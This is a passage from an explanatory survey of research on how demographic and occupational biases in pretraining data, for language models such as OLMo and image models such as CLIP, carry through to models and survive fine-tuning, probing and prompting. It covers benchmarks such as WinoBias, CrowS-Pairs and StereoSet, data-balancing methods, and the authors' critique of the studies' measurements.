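The swap reduced the share of stereotyped answers at every model size on WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model matches with a person in a given occupation. The largest model went from giving mostly stereotyped answers to giving mostly anti-stereotyped ones. The swap also lowered scores on CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones. The drop was clearest in the larger models, which had started with higher scores. The swap had little effect on the models' general language ability.

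This is strong evidence of cause and effect, since only the pronouns changed. However, the swap went far beyond balancing and made feminine pronouns much more common everywhere, so it changed how often each gender appeared as well as what each was associated with. If a model came to rate "she" as more likely for every occupation, it would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, even if it had learned nothing new about any particular job. That could explain part of the fall, but not a reversal on such a test.

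### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared an unaltered corpus, Dolma, with models trained on it. The models were OLMo 7B, an open language model pretrained on Dolma, and two versions that its developers had fine-tuned. One was fine-tuned on example answers to instructions, and the other, OLMo Instruct, was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

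For each of 220 occupations, one study took 100,000 Dolma documents that mentioned the occupation and counted the gendered words in the sentences where it appeared. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. For most occupations, the female share was below women's share of the US workforce.

The researchers then gave the models 23 prompts per occupation, such as the beginning of a sentence about a typical working day. Using four ways of sampling words, with 50 responses each, they generated over three million texts. They kept the texts that contained words for only one gender and measured how far the split between women and men was from 50:50. A score of 0.25 means a 75:25 split in either direction.

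| Occupations | Dolma | OLMo 7B | After example answers | OLMo Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Management | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average over all 220 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

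The original OLMo model followed the corpus closely. Occupations with a low female share in Dolma also had a low female share in the model's texts, where the gender split was usually more extreme. OLMo Instruct had the same average score as Dolma but the opposite skew, writing about women more often than men in most occupations. Traditionally male jobs still had a lower female share than other jobs, so part of the stereotype remained.

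Thaler and colleagues suggest that the later training data caused this change. In the example answers, 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female. The preferred answers were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones (an imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4%), which may have pushed the model further towards women. The prompts may also have contributed, because the original model received unfinished sentences and the other two received questions.

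The researchers conclude that OLMo 7B amplified the gender skew of occupations in its corpus, Dolma. The way the model sampled words is probably not the reason, since the choice of sampling method and prompt type explained less than 3% of the variation in the results. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference. In Dolma, the researchers counted every gendered word in a sentence with an occupation, including words about someone else, as in "the surgeon thanked her". This would bring the corpus counts for many occupations closer to an even split. They also discarded the model's texts that mentioned both genders, which would move the model's results further from an even split.

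The figure of 28 out of 220 also reflects both under-representation and association bias. If male words are more common than female words throughout Dolma, an occupation with no particular link to men will still appear more often with male words, as "engineer" did in the invented corpus.

### Scoring pairs of sentences

Much of the research on stereotypes in language models relies on two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both contain pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability. A score of 50% means the model has no overall preference.

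Because these tests need only probabilities, they work on models that have barely begun training and cannot yet answer questions. They can show whether a model's preferences move towards or away from the stereotypes in the test, but not how strong those preferences are, since a pair counts the same whether the stereotyped sentence is slightly or vastly more probable. A score of 50% can also hide strong preferences if the model prefers the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs and the other sentence in the rest.

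A low score may come from a model that has learned little. A network with random weights should score about 50%, because it cannot tell which sentence is more plausible. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) averaged scores from the two tests and compared the result with scores for grammar and general knowledge. More capable models had more stereotyped preferences, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine small models and 0.75 among 16 standard ones. A method that lowers the bias score might therefore have reduced the model's ability instead of removing a stereotype, so studies need to report ability alongside the bias score.

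Researchers have also questioned many of the original CrowS-Pairs sentences, and later studies often use a revised set. Even with the revised set, Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether fluctuations in the score during training reflected real changes in the model or an unreliable test. Both tests are intrinsic measures, and earlier research has found only a limited correlation between such measures and bias in downstream tasks.

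### When stereotypes appear in training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The models included three sizes of OLMo 2, a successor to the OLMo model in the Dolma study, and several Pythia models.

The scores rose early and then levelled off. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, they rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, around when its gains on general language tests began to slow. Some early rise is unavoidable because a model needs basic language ability before it can rate the stereotyped sentence in a pair as more likely, so the rise alone does not show that the model learned the stereotypes from the corpus.

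Yahia and colleagues calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) in samples of each model's pretraining text. For every sentence pair, they subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped wording from that of the stereotyped wording. They then tested whether pairs with a larger difference also showed a stronger model bias toward the stereotyped wording, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no positive correlation at the start of training. In both OLMo 2 and Pythia, the correlation was positive and significant by step 2,000, rose quickly and then remained fairly stable.

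The correlation is more informative than the overall score because it shows that the model's preferences are strongest where the associations in the corpus are strongest. But word associations are similar across large collections of English text, so the correlation does not prove that these corpora caused the preferences. PMI values from a corpus the model was not trained on might predict its preferences nearly as well.

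The researchers also compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Overall scores varied little, with standard deviations of 1.2 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. Scores for single categories varied much more. For example, the CrowS-Pairs score for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring seeds.

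### Changing the recipe

Another comparison used 25 models of the same size, each pretrained on a different selection or mixture of text. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but it raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised its score for physical appearance.

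StereoSet scores also did not change steadily as DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus, replaced more of Dolma in the training mix. The scores were as follows.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet score | 60.97 | 61.82 | 61.40 | 63.49 | 61.92 |

The mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher than either corpus alone, and 1.6 points higher than pure DCLM-Baseline. If the gain is real, developers can't predict a mixture's effect by averaging the effects of its parts. The gain could also be chance, because the comparison used one training run per recipe. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds, two runs on identical data would often differ by more than a point. That standard deviation is a rough estimate from smaller models.

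Quality filtering had different effects on different corpora. Yahia and colleagues examined models trained on only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest. On CrowS-Pairs, the filtering raised the score by 3.7 points for a mixture of Falcon and Common Crawl text and lowered it by 1.9 points for DCLM-Baseline. The increase is about twice the typical difference between two seeds, while the decrease is close to that difference. On StereoSet, the scores rose by 2 points and 1 point, respectively. Developers therefore can't assume that filtering for quality will also reduce stereotypes.

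### Stereotypes after further training

Later training on instructions and preferred answers changed the scores only slightly. Yahia and colleagues also measured the strength of the preferences as the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences. For occupational stereotypes, this difference rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three models.

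They then looked for the source of these preferences inside the models. They added noise to the word that names the group, which disrupts the preference, and restored the model's internal values one position at a time to see which ones brought it back. Values copied from the pretrained model restored the preference in the further-trained model about as well as that model's own values did, and the same held when values were copied in the other direction. They conclude that further training leaves the underlying associations in place and that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining.

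That seems to contradict the large changes in OLMo Instruct, but the two studies measured different behaviour. Thaler and colleagues counted the people in texts the model wrote, while Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to fixed sentences. Further training might lead a model to write about female engineers in answer to a question without changing which of two sentences it assigns the higher probability. The studies also used different models, so a fair comparison would apply both measures to the same model.

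### Cheaper pretraining experiments

Testing a change to the corpus usually means repeating pretraining, which takes a lot of computation. Trhlik and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs less computation among BabyLMs, small language models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Pretraining their chosen model took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

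The small model was first compared with BERT to check that it responds to debiasing in the same way. Across eight variants of existing methods, the changes in the two models' bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98. This figure is probably too optimistic, because the statistical method chooses the weights for bias and performance that make the two models agree most closely, which is easy to do with only eight points. Bias did mostly change in the same direction in both models.

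The researchers then altered the pretraining text. In the original corpus, male words were twice as common as female ones. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus 59% larger. This balanced both the frequency of each gender and its associations, since every role now occurred equally often with each gender. The stereotype score rose much less during training than with the original corpus. As a control, they added the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences, which reduced the score only slightly. The result held across four random seeds.

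Toxic text also contributed to the model's stereotypes. Deleting the 3.4% of sentences that a classifier had marked as toxic or hateful clearly lowered the stereotype score and slightly reduced language ability. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced ability by a similar amount but did not lower the stereotype score as much. When a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, the score barely fell, perhaps because the rewriting introduced new stereotypes. Toxicity filters may therefore weaken stereotypes even when, like C4's blocklist, they remove a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities.

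The best results came from a program that randomly changed the gender or race of people in the text. It lowered the stereotype score more than adding reversed sentences did, and slightly improved language ability. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models. All these results are averages of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, because the small models are too limited for more realistic tests. These models also learned by filling in hidden words, so the results may not extend to models that predict the next word.

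### Association tests for images

Models trained only on images have no words for groups or roles, so researchers test which pictures have similar features. Steed and Caliskan (2020) introduced a test of this kind in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. It compares two sets of target pictures, X and Y, such as men and women, with two sets of attribute pictures, A and B, such as offices and homes. For each target picture t, the score is

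s(t) = average cos(t, a) − average cos(t, b)

where cos measures the similarity between two pictures' features, and the averages run over the pictures a in A and b in B. The association is the average score in X minus the average score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. To see whether it could be due to chance, the test shuffles the labels X and Y many times and recalculates it.

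Steed and Caliskan found that the models reproduce eight associations psychologists had documented in people, including some involving race and gender. They suggest that the models learned these from stereotyped portrayals of people in online pictures. However, the tests are small, with about 200 images across 15 tests, according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning visual models*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo ran 39 tests for associations between groups and traits on 11 self-supervised networks with the same architecture and pretraining images. At a significance threshold of 0.01, contrastive networks had 8 to 12 associations in their final features, while a network trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated had none. Since the architecture and images were the same, the training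 method must affect which associations a network picks up.

They also found many associations in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing from any corpus. For 13 of these associations, they scrambled the pixels of the target pictures, which destroyed the objects but kept the colours, and 11 of the associations remained. Pictures of pleasant things tend to be brighter than those of unpleasant things, and pictures of light-skinned people are brighter than those of dark-skinned people, so even an untrained network can appear to link light skin with pleasantness. Shuffling the labels does not guard against this, because the difference in brightness is real. A better control is to compare each trained network with an untrained one, as Sirotkin and colleagues did.

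*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that adding pictures altered by an image generator to the pretraining data reduced but did not eliminate associations between groups and traits.

Models trained on captioned images can be tested with words. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) retrieved the 100 best-matching pictures for each of many words and measured how evenly they were spread across groups. The spread was least even by gender for occupations, and by race for words about religion, politics and education. A CLIP model that its developers had debiased for gender had a more even spread by gender than the other models, but the least even by race. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) instead measures how closely models match faces to statements about work, and repeats the comparison with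 shuffled labels to check whether the results could be due to chance.

### Balancing a billion captioned images

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the effect of the corpus by balancing it before training. Their method, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each image-caption pair a weight q between 0 and 1 and keeps the pair with that probability. For every group k and label r, the weights should satisfy

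| E[q (sₖ − πₖ)] | ≤ ε₁ and | E[q (sₖ − πₖ) yᵣ] | ≤ ε₂

where sₖ, yᵣ and πₖ are again the group entry, the label entry and the group's target share, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small tolerances. If both tolerances are zero, the first condition makes the group's share of the remaining data equal to its target. The second gives it the same share of the examples with each label, so the label no longer reveals anything about the group.

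In the earlier example of 800 photographs of men and 200 of women, with 80 male and six female engineers, M4 could reach equal shares by keeping all the women, six of the male engineers and 194 of the other men. Half of the remaining 400 photographs would show women, and 3% of each group would be engineers. Balancing would remove 60% of the photographs in this example, but it removed only about 10% of the real corpus, presumably because most web images don't show people whose gender the software could identify.

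M4 searches the weights that meet the conditions for those closest to keeping every example at the same rate. If no weights meet them all, it allows some violations but is designed to keep them small. It updates its settings after each example, so it can process billions of examples in sequence.

The genders and occupations came from an image classifier and a word search of the captions. M4 records the image and caption results as separate entries because merging them can hide a skew. In an example with eight image-caption pairs, gender and occupation are strongly correlated in both the images and the captions, but in opposite directions. Merging the entries makes the correlation disappear, although each encoder would still learn from a skewed set.

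### Frequency and associations change at different speeds

The researchers trained each CLIP model on one billion image-caption pairs from WebLI, a collection of web images. Some models were trained on only the original data or only the balanced data. Others started on one and switched to the other after 10% or 90% of training. With two model sizes, two feature sizes and three random seeds for each set-up, the researchers trained more than 150 models.

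Researchers measured representation bias by having each model choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, which mostly show objects and animals. Training on more of the original data did not reduce the preference for one gender, but balancing the data did. The result depended mainly on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10%. Models lost most of their preference when training ended on balanced data but regained it when training ended on the original data.

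The test for association bias used three collections of pictures of people to compare how strongly the model linked each occupation to men and to women. Longer training on the original data strengthened these associations, while training on balanced data weakened them. The amount of training on balanced data mattered more than whether it came before or after the original data, so a short period of balanced training at the end removed only a little of the bias.

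Alabdulmohsin and colleagues don't explain why the two biases behave differently. Perhaps a general preference for "man" depends on a small shift in the features of two words, which a model can correct quickly. Associations with occupations involve many words and visual details, and each may take many new examples to correct. Whatever the cause, a developer who wants to remove associations should balance the data from the start.

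The "fine-tuning" in this experiment was a switch to balanced data at the end of training, during which the model was still matching images with captions. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when someone fine-tunes the encoder on labelled data for another task.

### Objects that stand in for gender

Balancing gender across occupations may not stop a model from associating the two if other objects connect them. A cockpit looks like a machine, so if machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the corpus, the model may still link pilots with men. The researchers therefore made another version of the data in which gender was also uncorrelated with 42 proxies suggested by a language model, including briefcases, tools and cars.

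Adding the proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with more features and more training data. This makes sense because the test used pictures of objects. If tools no longer occur more often with men in the training data, a picture of a hammer should not make the model more likely to choose "man".

Association bias was higher with the proxies than when only gender and occupation were balanced, probably because M4 could not meet all the conditions at once. With dozens of extra conditions, it would have to allow larger violations of those on occupations, which the association test measures. In theory, an incomplete list of proxies can also increase bias, because removing one link may leave another that it had partly cancelled out.

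### The effect on accuracy

Balanced data improved the models' average accuracy at classifying pictures but made them worse at matching pictures with captions in standard tests. The models could distinguish women from men as well as before, so their reduced bias did not come from losing that ability.

The change in accuracy came mainly from having fewer pictures of people. Balancing removed about a quarter of the adults that an object detector had found in the data. That matters little for ImageNet, but about 40% of the captions in COCO, one of the matching tests, mention people. Randomly removing examples with people, without balancing, changed accuracy in the same way. Replacing words such as "female" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones kept the examples with people in the corpus and largely avoided the loss.

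The trade-off also disappeared when they used better data and a newer training method. They removed pairs whose image and caption matched poorly, then trained SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, on ten billion examples with and without balancing. Balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%. On COCO, the share of images with a correct caption among the model's top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

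One test of association bias in SigLIP paired a picture of a man with a picture of a woman and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each having a given occupation. For the most biased occupation in one set of faces, the difference between the two probabilities fell from 39 to 30 percentage points, which still left a split of about 65% for one gender and 35% for the other.

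## When fine-tuning keeps, weakens or replaces what pretraining left

Tests of a pretrained model show which stereotypes and gaps it has before anyone adapts it. Users then adapt it by writing prompts, training a classifier on its features or retraining its weights, and each method leaves different parts of the model unchanged. Experiments on whether bias survives adaptation have reached opposite conclusions. Some kept the encoder frozen while others retrained all of it, and their labelled data differed even more.

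### What each way of adapting can change

| Way of adapting | What changes | Can it restore a distinction missing from the features? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Only the input | Only if the prompt supplies it |
| Linear probe | A new final layer | No |
| Normalisation statistics | Averages and spreads inside the encoder, plus the final layer | Only if poor scaling had hidden it |
| Gradual unfreezing | The final layer, then more and more of the encoder | Sometimes, depending on the layers |
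| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Yes, with suitable labelled examples |

Normalisation statistics exist in many image networks, which rescale each internal value x as

γ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that value over the training images, and γ and β are learned weights. A developer can recompute μ and σ on new images without any labels.

A probe cannot recover information that a frozen encoder has discarded, because it gives the same score to any two patients with the same features. This limit hurt the minority in the PCA example, where the encoder had dropped direction 3.

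Full fine-tuning can bring the lost direction back, but only with the right examples. The PCA encoder is a grid of weights that turns three measurements into two features. When fine-tuning updates the grid, one labelled example changes the weight between measurement j and feature i in proportion to

(p − y) wᵢ xⱼ

where p is the predicted probability, y is the true label (0 or 1), wᵢ is the final layer's weight on feature i, and xⱼ is the measurement. Everyone in the majority has x₃ = 0, so no number of majority examples can change the weights for direction 3. Labelled members of the minority can, as could other people who vary in the same way.

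If the features barely distinguish two groups, a probe cannot treat the groups very differently. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measures how distinguishable the groups are by the total variation distance, ε. Among people with the same true label, ε is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that a person's features fall in any one region. The features that a probe calls positive form one such region, so the groups' sensitivities and false positive rates can each differ by at most ε. If ε is 0.02, neither gap can exceed two percentage points, however unbalanced the labelled data.

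### Associations that the labelled data cannot reach

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, worked out what fine-tuning keeps in a simple case. A logistic regression starts from pretrained weights w₀ and trains on labelled examples that vary in only some directions. If the loss has a minimum and training reaches it, the final weights are

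w = w* + P w₀

where w* depends only on the labelled data, and P keeps the part of w₀ at right angles to every labelled example. The labelled data therefore determine the model's behaviour on inputs like those in the fine-tuning set, while pretraining determines its behaviour on inputs that differ from them in new directions.

Suppose a pretrained classifier scores a face as old by adding 1 × wrinkles and 2 × male, where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. A developer then fine-tunes it on women only. The weight on wrinkles may change, but every update to the weight on "male" is multiplied by zero, so the classifier still adds two points for men. Adding men to the labelled data, with age balanced between the sexes, would let training reduce that weight.

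Salman and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as age. They pretrained a network, with labels, to tell old faces from young ones on data where the men were mostly old and the women mostly young. They then adapted it on photographs of women only, half of them old and half young. The adapted model still classified men as old more often, whether they trained only a probe or fine-tuned the whole network.

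The bias also remained when they trained a probe on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age. Missing directions in the labelled data cannot explain that result. Perhaps the frozen features had merged signs of age and sex so thoroughly that no reweighting could separate them.

Salman and colleagues used an artificial bias to compare a probe with full fine-tuning. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, pretrained a network on the labelled collection and adapted it to tasks whose images had no square. Adding the square to test images then caused errors, though fewer after full fine-tuning than with a probe. When they added squares to the fine-tuning images at random, so that a square did not predict the label, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but a probe did not remove all of it. The number of squares in the pretraining images had no clear effect on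 how much bias transferred. These results may not hold for demographic associations, because a bright square is far easier to detect than most signs of a person's age or sex.

Fine-tuning on women alone can also work well. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, and models trained on it to predict hair colour tend to fail on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited photographs of women to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, then fully fine-tuned a CLIP model on 64 of these images. The model was accurate overall and, relative to its overall accuracy, did much better on its worst group than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

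In both experiments, predictions for men depended largely on pretraining. Salman and colleagues had taught their network to link men with old age, whereas CLIP's features apparently let what it learned about women's hair carry over to men's. Whether a narrow labelled set causes harm can therefore depend on the pretrained model.

### Correcting a bias through the labelled data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, fine-tuned every layer and found that the fine-tuning data could counteract much of the bias from pretraining. Using labelled images, they pretrained one network to classify faces as men or women, which gave it strongly gendered features, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 CelebA images to detect 11 other attributes and measured the difference in false positive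 rates between women and men.

The gendered network had a larger gap than the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the labelled data and harder to see than gender. This bias faded as the labelled set grew. The two kinds of pretraining led to similar gaps with about 512 labelled images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

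Wang and Russakovsky then changed the fine-tuning data, this time including two networks pretrained without labels, MoCo and SimCLR. In the test set, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The researchers raised that share in the fine-tuning data by choosing different images or giving some existing ones more weight. The results for MoCo are below, and a negative gap means more false positives among men.

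| Women's share of people with eye bags | AUROC, new images | Gap, new images | AUROC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A small change to the labelled data cut the gap by almost half with no loss of ranking accuracy. The table does not show how much of the original gap came from pretraining, because the labelled data were themselves skewed at 20%. MoCo had the largest gap of the five starting points tested, one of which had random weights, but the starting points also differed in many other ways.

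The researchers also tested under-representation, using networks pretrained with labels. They pretrained one network on only one variant of a category, such as blond hair within light hair, and a second on the other variant. After fine-tuning on 128 images with the two variants equally common, the AUROC for a variant was 0.124 higher on average if pretraining had included it. In another test, the variant missing from pretraining accounted for only 10% of the positive fine-tuning examples. Raising its share to 30% compensated for the missing pretraining in six of 12 cases with 128 images, and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

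Their most realistic test used photographs of household objects from many countries. A network pretrained on ImageNet named the right object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on a more geographically diverse collection. Both were fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of them from the same collection as the test photographs. Increasing that share to 20%, or about 13 more images, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. This shows that labelled data can compensate for a skewed corpus, but the corpus may still matter, because the other network might have improved as well.

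Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That is consistent with the yellow-square result, but the link between men and old age also survived full fine-tuning. The difference in labelled data explains this better, because Wang and Russakovsky included both women and men, while Salman and colleagues left men out. Frozen layers don't always preserve such correlations. Wang and Russakovsky point to earlier work that overcame them by retraining only the last layer, though with about 130,000 labelled images.

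### When changing the labelled data fails

Steed and colleagues built their occupation and toxicity classifiers from RoBERTa, a language model that learned without labels by predicting hidden words. They fully fine-tuned it on more than 400,000 biographies for the occupation task and almost 130,000 Wikipedia discussion comments for the toxicity task. They then used regression to compare two possible sources of the disparities: the pretrained model's associations and the skew in the labelled data.

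For the biographies, the labelled data explained almost all of the bias. When the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" rose by 10%, the classifier's sensitivity for women relative to men rose by 6.5%. Reducing the pretrained model's gender association by the amount a debiasing method had achieved for nurses corresponded to only a 0.5% change in this relative sensitivity. Pretraining mattered more for toxicity. A 10% rise in the share of comments mentioning a group that were toxic corresponded to a 6.3% higher false positive rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the pretrained model's negative associations corresponded to a 3.7% higher rate.

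Changing the labelled data had little effect on disparities in the pretrained models. Steed and colleagues balanced "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, and the pattern of disparities stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 between before and after. In the toxicity task, they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay". The correlation with the original pattern was 0.93 for the pretrained model and 0.09 for a network that started from random weights.

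The missing-directions theory fits the second result. A word that never appears in the labelled data keeps the associations it acquired in pretraining, and RoBERTa classified a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. Deleting mentions of a group is therefore a poor way to remove a pretrained bias, because it also deletes the harmless sentences that could correct it.

The correlation would be just as high if every gap shrank by half, so it does not show that the disparities stayed the same size. Even with the pretrained model, each 10% cut in mentions was associated with a 7.2% lower false positive rate. The network with random weights was also much less accurate (67.4% against 94.3%), which may partly explain why its pattern of errors was different.

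The result of balancing the biographies is harder to explain. Steed and colleagues suggest that balancing changes the number of biographies but not the contexts in which words appear. They had already removed the pronouns, so the classifier must have been using other words. If female surgeons' biographies resemble those of another occupation more closely than male surgeons' do, equal numbers need not produce equal sensitivity.

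### Frozen encoders joined to a language model

Systems that answer questions about pictures often combine a CLIP image encoder with a language model. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured bias in 29 CLIP models and chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They froze each one, joined it to the same frozen language model and trained only a small connector between the two. All ten systems learned captioning and question answering from the same data.

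The researchers then calculated 28 correlations between bias in the CLIP model and bias in the finished system, using several measures of gender, skin-tone and ethnicity bias. No measure or task gave a consistent pattern. Most of the correlations were weak, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

Ramos and colleagues propose that training makes the systems converge, because each connector has to produce features that suit the same language model. To test this, they measured how similar each model's features were for every pair of pictures, then compared these similarities between models. The average agreement rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 after the connectors.

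This supports their explanation, but they go too far in concluding that pretraining bias is largely irrelevant. With ten models, only a correlation of about 0.65 or more would have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The encoders differed in architecture and amount of training, but nobody had varied the demographics of their pretraining data. A demographic skew common to all ten could have affected every system equally without producing a correlation.

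The measure of pretraining bias also ranked models differently depending on the test pictures. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over all pictures had the highest on pictures containing guitars. Across the 29 models, gender bias on sports pictures was almost uncorrelated with overall gender bias (−0.01). A single bias score is therefore unlikely to predict a model's behaviour on another task.

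### Prompting

Prompting should preserve the most of what pretraining left, since it changes none of the model's weights. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on the WinoBias sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to one of two occupations. The study calculated how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". It measured this first from the model's ordinary continuation of the text, then with a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples.

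Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 in every model. On a separate question-answering test, it was 0.99 for socioeconomic status and at least 0.98 for age, but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

Strong correlations are unsurprising when the weights, the sentences and the measure all stay the same. They show that bias persists under prompting, but not that the pretraining corpus caused it, and Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. Correlations can also stay strong when bias falls substantially. In the biggest model, Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a multiple-choice question, yet the ranking of occupations by bias stayed almost the same.

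Adding worked examples to the prompt had a moderate effect. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, with more for the most biased occupations, reduced the average bias from 28% to 15%, but the correlation was still 0.91. A prompting method that first replaces the key terms with neutral placeholders lowered the bias to about 6% and the correlation to 0.69, but in two other models the correlation stayed above 0.9. Telling Llama 3 8B that all or most people in a job were of the less expected sex turned the correlation negative (−0.62 and −0.47), meaning its predictions now favoured the opposite stereotypes.

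Fine-tuning on instructions, which does change the weights, left the same pattern. The correlation between the original and instruction-tuned versions was 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B, and the average bias fell only from 41% to 34% for Mistral and from 31% to 29% for Falcon. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a more mixed result for Olmo-3-7B, in which fine-tuning on example answers doubled the overall proportion of biases from 17.8% to 35.8%. Biases that the paper's score ranks as deeper more often kept the pretrained model's preferred answer, while shallower ones more often came from the new examples. Fine-tuning can therefore add biases while preserving old ones.

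### Updating part of the encoder

A developer can also update only a small part of the encoder, a middle option between a probe and full fine-tuning. Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021), in *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*, compared five options on one network. They pretrained it with SimCLR on 162,770 CelebA images without labels, then trained it to predict all 40 attributes from the same images with labels. For each attribute, they split the test images by each of the other attributes and recorded F1 in the worse group. The table gives the median across attributes and the score for the split between bald people and everyone else.

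| Updated besides the final layer | Worst-group F1, median | Worst-group F1, bald or not | F1 gap, bald or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Normalisation statistics | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Statistics and their learned scales and offsets | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Statistics and skip connections | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Everything | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Updating the statistics, which are 0.35% of the network's parameters, brought the worst-off groups most of the way to the score reached by full fine-tuning. Most of this gain was a general improvement in accuracy, since the median gap between groups stayed at 0.03 to 0.04 throughout. For bald people, who appear in 2% of the images, the gap narrowed substantially only when the researchers retrained more of the encoder.

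The frozen network may have done badly because SimCLR trains on cropped and recoloured pictures, whose statistics differ from those of ordinary pictures. Adapting the statistics does not always help, however. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that doing so for self-supervised networks did not necessarily improve a linear probe on ImageNet. In *K for the Price of 1* (2018), it lowered accuracy on three of four tasks, including car recognition, where accuracy fell from 51.4% to 43.6%. Training the scales and offsets as well raised that score to 75.9%. Neither paper compares groups of people.

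In *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a pretrained network it is best to retrain. They pretrained small three-layer networks with a version of SimCLR on hospital records, sleep recordings and phone data, then fine-tuned them with different layers frozen. They measured unfairness as the average distance from 1 of several ratios between groups, such as the ratio of false positive rates.

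For hospital deaths, the best self-supervised network, with only part of its encoder retrained, scored 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a network trained entirely with labels. For depression, the scores were 0.17 and 0.23. Freezing or retraining the whole encoder gave worse results in both tasks, and for sleep there was no clear difference. The depression result means little because the two networks had AUROCs of 0.524 and 0.534, and a model that is almost guessing can easily make similar errors in every group. In the hospital task, the AUROC for Black patients was still 0.070 below the overall figure, compared with 0.077 with labelled training. Yfantidou and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so their study compares training methods and does not measure how bias carries over from a corpus.

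### Choosing whom to label

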